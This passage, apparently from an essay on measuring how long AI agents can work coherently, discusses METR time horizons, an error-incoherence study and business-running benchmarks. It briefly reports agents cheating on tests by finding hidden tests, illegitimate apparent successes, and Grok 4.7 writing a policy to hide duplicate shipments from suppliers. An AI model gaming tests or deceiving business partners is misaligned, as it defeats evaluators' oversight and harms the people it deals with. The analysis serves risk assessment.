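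The models' release dates are an even bigger problem. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the models were released over most of a year. Release order predicts these five models' balances exactly as well as their horizons do, with a correlation of 0.9 in both cases. The only hint that horizons add any information beyond release date is that GPT-5.4 came out a month after Opus 4.6 and had both a shorter horizon and a lower balance.

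Some models without a METR horizon seem to break the pattern. Fable 5.1 earned about half as much as Opus 4.7, although a roughly comparable Anthropic model wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is weak evidence that a model can be excellent at hard tasks and mediocre at long ones, because dozens of agents with a strict checker produced the proof. The balance also now depends too much on business skill for either the agreement in the table or the exceptions to settle whether endurance is a separate capability.

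### Do failures become more random?

Success rates also can't show whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from that average. The error-incoherence measure is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its errors follow no consistent pattern.

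For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. Suppose a task has two tests. An agent that always passes one and always fails the other has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer attempts mostly come from harder tasks, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each science question or coding task at the median length. The longer attempts were still substantially more incoherent, although their average accuracy was about the same.

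This is evidence that length and randomness go together even when the task stays the same, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. A model that starts down a confusing path may both reason for longer and give an unusual answer. When the researchers increased the length themselves by giving models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra length alone caused the randomness, we would expect error-incoherence to rise.

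Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on error-incoherence depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest. Error-incoherence can rise even when a model improves, because it is the share of error that comes from variance. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

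The result most relevant to endurance comes from an artificial task, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model then had to continue from its own previous steps. Error-incoherence rose as the sequences grew, and as model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to suggest that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it over a long sequence of actions. This difference in rates gives some support for treating the two as separate abilities, but an accumulation of small errors would also make variance grow, even if there were no separate ability.

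Error-incoherence also differs from losing coherence during a run, because it compares runs with each other and can't show when one of them goes wrong. An agent could run a sensible discount shop in one attempt and a sensible luxury shop in the next, behaving differently but coherently each time. Another agent that mistook every late delivery for theft would ruin every run but score close to 0 on error-incoherence.

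### What depends on the answer

Researchers who assess AI risk want to know whether an agent could pursue a harmful aim for days without help. A long time horizon doesn't establish this, because an agent may need only hours to do work that takes a person a week, and METR's tasks contain no people who might notice what the agent was doing. METR raises the case of an AI with a three-year horizon, and asks whether it could replace a person for three years with normal feedback from a manager or with no feedback. A METR researcher said this question had no right answer with the tasks METR had at the time.

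The usual 50% horizon also doesn't show how unreliable an agent can be on much shorter tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 70 minutes when it must succeed 80% of the time, and Metavert found that the 80% horizon was roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon across six recent models. Metavert also cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. An agent that has to complete a dozen such tasks in a row would probably fail at least one, though it might recover or try again.

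How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants a program written should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure. A risk assessor who wants to know what the model could achieve if it ignored the rules might reasonably give it some credit for finding the hidden tests. The 11-hour and 270-hour figures therefore partly measure different things, though neither is precise.

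A short horizon isn't reassuring either. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Yet the same model built the compiler. If endurance comes largely from the harness, an evaluator who tests a model in a simple loop may greatly underestimate how long it could run in a better harness. A capable coding agent could probably write a basic harness for itself, which needs little more than a loop, some files and a way to restart. Finding a good checker would be harder, because there is no clear-cut test of whether a plan to gain influence is working, as there is of whether a program compiles.

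Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that their tasks had no serious flaws in what the models were trained to aim for. If the training goal is wrong, they worry that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

Agents can already keep up some unwanted behaviour for a long time. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, and a note like that can remain through any number of compactions. Good behaviour can last too. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times across its competitive games and rejected it every time.

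Some evaluators test long operation directly. Backlund and Petersson warned that developers who optimized for Vending-Bench might speed up development of the ability it was meant to monitor, which is acquiring money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world, so the test runs in real time. In the first results, one business that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. A well-managed new business can easily lose that much, so such a loss is almost no evidence of whether the agent kept track of what it was doing.

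AI companies have mostly offered demonstrations, such as Anthropic's office shop and the day-long coding sessions, without saying how many attempts failed. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomy, but its time-horizon runs have limits on tokens and time, so they can't show what an agent would do in its second week. A company that relied on the time horizon alone to decide when an agent needs closer supervision could miss a model with a modest horizon and a very good harness.
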